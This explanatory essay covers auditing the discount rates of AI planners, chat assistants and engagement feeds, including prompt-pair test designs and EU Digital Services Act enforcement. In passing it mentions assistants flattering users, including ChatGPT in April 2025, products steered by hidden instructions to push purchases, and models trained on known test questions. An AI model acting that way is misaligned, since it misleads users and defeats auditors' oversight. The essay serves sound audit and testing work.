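An auditor can't infer a system's discount rate from its recommendations. Suppose a planner recommends draining a town's wetland. It may discount at 3.5% a year and value the wetland's fish and flood protection at 2 million a year, which makes draining worth 71.1 million and keeping the wetland 57.1 million. Or it may discount at 1% and value them at only 0.8 million a year, which makes the figures 90.2 million and 80 million. A councillor who dislikes the advice should dispute the discount rate in the first case and the value of the fish and flood protection in the second.

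Econometricians call this an identification problem. Rawat defines identification as the ability of data to distinguish the true model from others that would produce the same observations. The economist John Rust studied how the manager of a bus garage decided when to replace engines. Rust in 1994, and Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar in 2002, showed that an analyst can't infer the discount factor from even unlimited data on such choices without assuming something about the rewards.

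To see why, let Q(s, a) be the total value, for a patient planner, of taking action a in state s and choosing well afterwards. Now take a planner that ignores the future entirely, and give it an immediate reward equal to Q(s, a). It ranks every action just as the patient planner does, so the two always make the same choices. The same trick works for any other discount factor γ′, with the reward

R′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ′ × (expected value of the next state)

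Magnac and Thesmar also showed what would help, which is something that changes the later consequences of a choice but not its immediate reward. The delay itself can do this. Suppose one system discounts at 3.5% and values preventing a certain flood at 2 million, while another discounts at 1% and values it at 1.57 million. If the flood is ten years away, both would spend up to 1.42 million today to prevent it. If the same flood is forty years away, the system using 3.5% would spend up to 0.51 million and the system using 1% up to 1.05 million. Dividing one answer by the other removes the unknown value of the flood:

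1 + r = (P₁₀/P₄₀)^(1/30)

P₁₀ and P₄₀ are the most a system would spend at each delay, and r is its discount rate.

The flood has to stay equally bad in every other respect. If a system assumes that the damage will grow by 1.5% a year, its 3.5% discount rate will look like 2%. The auditor can prevent this by stating the damage, its probability and people's incomes in the question. With incomes fixed, the rate should be close to δ. If the auditor asks again with incomes growing by 2% a year, the rate should rise by about 2% times η.

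Economists who study people usually can't choose the delays they observe. Rawat points out that reinforcement learning researchers can vary their simulators however they like. Similarly, an auditor can ask a planner or a chat assistant the same question thousands of times, changing only the date. It is best for the question to involve a single delayed effect, because the answer to a more complicated one may fit more than one discount rate. For example, a system that is indifferent about opening the quarry with two break-even rates might discount at either 10% or 20%.

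### Testing a chat assistant

The basic test is a pair of prompts that differ only in the delay. The delays should run from months to centuries, because very different ways of discounting can give similar results over ten years. This table shows the most that three imaginary assistants would spend now to prevent 1 million of damage.

| Delay | Constant 3% | 3%, but nothing counts after year 30 | Hyperbolic, k = 0.05 per year |
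|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 971,000 | 971,000 | 952,000 |
| 10 years | 744,000 | 744,000 | 667,000 |
| 50 years | 228,000 | 0 | 286,000 |
| 200 years | 2,700 | 0 | 91,000 |

The auditor should also push both options back by the same amount, to catch an assistant whose advice will reverse as the date approaches.

Every question needs a second version with the options in reverse order, because an assistant that always picks the first option can look moderately patient. An assistant that passes this check on one type of question may still fail it on another. In the small Qwen model that Rios-Sialer and colleagues studied most closely, the choice followed the order of the options when the question set a short deadline, but the preference held in both orders when there was no deadline.

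An auditor can test for flattery by changing the user's stated identity. The answer should stay the same when the question is about other people's welfare, such as the harm from a flood in 2126. The auditor also needs a neutral control sentence, such as "I am writing from a laptop", because any added sentence can change the answers a little. Kunkel and colleagues found that answers varied by about 5% on average when they raised temperature, the setting that controls a model's randomness, from 0 to 0.1.

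A company that builds a product on someone else's model can add instructions that users never see. Mazyaki and colleagues treat a model's responsiveness to future-oriented instructions as useful for personalising advice, but a shop could use the same responsiveness to make its assistant favour buying now. The auditor therefore has to test the finished product as well as the underlying model.

None of this shows what an assistant does when someone simply asks for help, so the audit also needs open-ended requests about pensions, diets and land. Scorers shouldn't know which version of the assistant wrote each reply or what result the auditor expects. They should record which option the reply recommends and whether it mentions the later costs, not how forward-looking it sounds. Some tests should use long conversations, since Rios-Sialer and colleagues warn that a model's handling of time may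 shift over several turns.

Finally, the auditor has to repeat the tests after every update, with enough questions to detect a change. By the usual statistical standards, the auditor needs about 1,600 answers from each version to detect a rise from 50% to 55% in how often an assistant chooses to wait. Testing at this scale is practical, since Rios-Sialer and colleagues ran nearly all their experiments on one laptop and say the whole study could be reproduced within two weeks.

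They also suggest monitoring a model's internal representation of time while it runs, and intervening if that representation drifts. An outside auditor would need access to the model's internals to do this. The method is also not yet ready for practical use, because in their own experiments the model represented time horizons clearly but still chose payments that missed the deadline.

### Testing a feed that is already running

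A feed affects people's behavior for months, so an auditor can't test it with questions alone. The most reliable method is to keep a randomly chosen group of users on the old ranking for a year or more and compare them with everyone else. Pinterest's tests lasted three to four weeks, which is long enough to detect an increase in saved images but too short to detect months of worse sleep.

The comparison needs surveys about sleep, mood and regret that include people who have left the platform. Suppose 900 users rate their wellbeing at 7 and 100 rate it at 2, for an average of 6.5. If the unhappy 100 quit and the platform surveys only the rest, the average rises to 7 although nobody is better off.

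Comparison groups are harder to defend when the change being tested is meant to protect users. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026) describes an internal TikTok review, first reported by Bloomberg, of a control group of about 10% of users. TikTok withheld from this group design changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. A 16-year-old who took his own life in 2022 was in this group. We can't tell from his case whether the changes would have protected him, but a platform could at least leave minors out of such a group, keep it small and decide in advance what result would end the test.

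Long-term results also take years to arrive, and the feed will have changed by then. In 2019, Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang proposed a shortcut called the surrogate index. The analyst first uses older data on people whose long-term outcome is known to build a model that predicts that outcome from several short-term measures. The analyst then runs a short experiment, applies the model to everyone in it, and compares the average prediction with and without the change. In a California job-training experiment, employment over the first year and a half was enough to estimate the effect on employment over nine years.

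The method assumes that the change affects the long-term outcome only through the short-term measures, and that those measures predict the outcome as well for today's users as they did for the people in the older data. Suppose that, in past data, each extra weekly visit was associated with 0.1 points more wellbeing a year later. The platform introduces autoplay, visits rise from 10 a week to 14, and the index predicts a gain of 0.4. But autoplay also makes people sleep less, which lowers their wellbeing by 1 point, so the true effect is a loss of 0.6. The platform would have caught this by asking about sleep in the first month, but only if someone had thought to include the question.

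Doctors used to give some heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because irregular heartbeats predicted death. In 1989 a randomised trial reported that two of those drugs suppressed the irregular heartbeats, but that more patients died taking them than taking a placebo.

Relying on a poor short-term measure can also break the law. In July 2026 the European Commission fined the online marketplace AliExpress €550 million. According to The Brussels Times' *EU fines AliExpress €550m as moderation failures leave users at risk*, one reason was that the company judged its moderation by a single number that didn't measure how well it kept illegal products from appearing or reappearing.

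### What European law lets an auditor see

The Commission imposed that fine under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Union's law on online services. The DSA's strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Five of its articles matter most for an audit of how a feed weighs later effects.

| Article | What it requires | Limits for this purpose |
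|---|---|---|
| 27 | Platforms explain the main criteria behind their recommendations and why some matter more | They needn't publish any numbers |
| 34 | The largest services assess systemic risks every year, including serious harm to physical and mental wellbeing | It covers "foreseeable" effects but sets no time horizon |
| 35 | They take reasonable and effective measures against those risks | It leaves much of the choice of measures to the company |
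| 37 | An independent auditor checks them every year, at their expense | The auditor checks compliance with the Act, not whether the weight is a good one |
| 40 | Regulators and approved researchers can get data | Researchers must be studying systemic risks, and companies can object that a request would expose trade secrets |

Article 40 is the most useful because it lets the Commission demand an explanation of how a recommendation algorithm works and how the company tested it. The Commission could therefore ask for a feed's γ and what counts as a step. Outside researchers have a narrower right. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) reports that the campaign group AlgorithmWatch is using this right to investigate whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites. A researcher could use it to ask for a feed's long-run comparison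 groups.

Companies have published their yearly audits since late 2024. Mondaq's *When A Chatbot Becomes A Search Engine* describes these audits as verifying that a company's risk assessments and protective measures are adequate. The published reports grade compliance with each duty separately. A platform could therefore pass without anyone checking how much weight its ranking gives to long-term welfare against present gains.

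### The Commission's cases on addictive design

The Commission has gone further than auditors are required to. In February 2026 it announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's design breaks the Act, partly because endless scrolling can put users into what it called "autopilot mode" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). The Commission thought TikTok's screen-time tools were too easy to dismiss. It wanted the company to phase out infinite scroll, introduce effective breaks, including at night, and adapt its recommendations (Computer Weekly, *European Commission: TikTok’s addictive design breaches EU law*).

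In July the European Commission made a similar preliminary finding against Facebook and Instagram, reported in Euronews' *EU demands Facebook and Instagram dismantle 'addictive' design features* (2026). In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, published on 6 November, the Commission objects that TikTok's algorithm keeps showing people more of whatever they interact with, even when the subject is sadness, isolation or body image.

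This case comes closest to an audit of the weight. Investigators analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists and psychiatrists, and deliberately chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules. Officials told Martin and other journalists that such videos can look harmless individually but do damage through repetition. A ranking that scores each video separately can't account for that damage, whatever its discount factor.

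The Commission also found that tapping "not interested" stops working after a while. Its explanation, reported in Qazinform's *TikTok faces EU scrutiny over harmful ‘rabbit hole’ recommendations*, is that the algorithm gives viewing time priority over what users say they want to see less of. Its suggested remedies include dropping viewing time as a signal and testing the algorithm regularly. Present bias distorts viewing time, so dropping that signal would probably give more weight to what users want on reflection, though the Commission doesn't mention discounting.

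All these findings are preliminary, and the companies dispute them. TikTok called the November findings "fundamentally inaccurate" in a statement quoted in NDTV Profit's *EU Escalates TikTok Probe Over Algorithmic Rabbit Holes*. The case over addiction to Facebook and Instagram was still open at the start of December, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta bows to EU pressure, pledges two-click reporting of illegal content*. By the end of August the Commission had fined X, Temu and AliExpress a total of €870 million under the Act, but none of the three fines was for addictive design. A case against the retailer Shein does cover addictive features, according to Jahangir (2026) in *EU Turns to Online Marketplaces After Record AliExpress Fine*.

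Isola (2026) observes in *How Have Platforms Addressed Addictive Design Under the DSA* that "addictive design" has no precise definition, which is a difficulty for the Commission. Isola treats it as a property of the whole service, which combines features such as autoplay with user data and a ranking built to keep people there. That is sensible, but it makes it hard for a company to know when it has done enough. The KIDS Act, a law the Commission proposed in September, is more specific. It would forbid platforms from relying solely on engagement when they recommend things to children.

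### Chat assistants and ecological effects

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, making it the first chat assistant under the strictest rules of the Digital Services Act. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. It will have to assess risks to users' mental and physical wellbeing. It will also have to pay for a yearly outside audit and give approved researchers access to data, as Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU* explains.

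It isn't settled how much of ChatGPT these duties cover. The designation rests on its search function, which has about 159 million monthly users in the EU, but many conversations involve no search. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that ordinary chat could count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess under Article 34. If they are right, OpenAI would have to assess problems like ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025, at least where it harms users' mental health. Otherwise, the rules might cover the same bad advice only when ChatGPT had searched the web first. Article 27 may not help either, because it applies to online platforms rather than search engines.

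Neither Article 34 nor the Commission's summary of it mentions ecological harm, so a chat assistant that advised every farmer in Europe to drain their land would probably not breach the Act on that ground. The EU's separate AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious environmental harm, but only after it happens, and a wetland adviser wouldn't obviously count as high-risk. European law is more likely to apply to the drainage project than to the software. A land-drainage scheme may need an environmental impact assessment, which must describe long-term and permanent effects, but the town still decides how to weigh those effects against the crops.

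### Company data, gamed tests and distant effects

An auditor who depends on a company for both data and fees may not learn much that the company would rather hide. The TikTok case suggests that this dependence matters less than it seems, since an official said the Commission's tests "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm", though the Commission also obtained internal documents and spent two and a half years building its testing tools. Independent researchers have neither advantage, and X was fined partly for failing to give them access to public data.

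A town that buys a planner can protect itself by requiring in the contract that the supplier hand over the simulator, the reward function and γ, so that someone else can rerun the planner with other settings. Such tests could also matter in court. Chapman and colleagues point out that suing a developer for negligence requires showing that the harm was foreseeable, which is difficult with an opaque learned policy. If a test had already shown that the planner empties a slow-growing fishery at its chosen γ, the developer would struggle to argue that the collapse was unforeseeable.

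Suppliers can game disclosure as well. A supplier under pressure to lower its discount rate could publish 1%, quietly cut the wetland's value to 0.8 million a year and still recommend draining it. Because of the identification problem, some such adjustment is always available. An auditor therefore has to check both the published rate and the yearly values, then vary the delays to see whether the system actually uses either.

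Developers can also train a model on a known test. Kirby's 27 questions are easy to find, so a good score on them is weak evidence. The Commission keeps its methods secret for this reason, although secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether the tests are fair. Most audits would do better to publish their method and past questions, as exam boards do, and keep the next set private until the test is over.

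The most serious objection is that nobody can observe effects on later generations in time to correct them, but this applies more to the forecast than to the weight. An auditor can check now whether the planner applies the discount rate it declares. If the town floods in 2126, that will show whether the planner predicted floods well, not whether 1% was the right rate. A surrogate index can't replace the missing observations, because it needs past cases with known outcomes, and no AI system's advice has a century of known results. One way to test the forecast is to give the flood model only the data available in 1976 and compare its predictions with the fifty years that followed. Even a model that passes might fail in a climate unlike any in its data.
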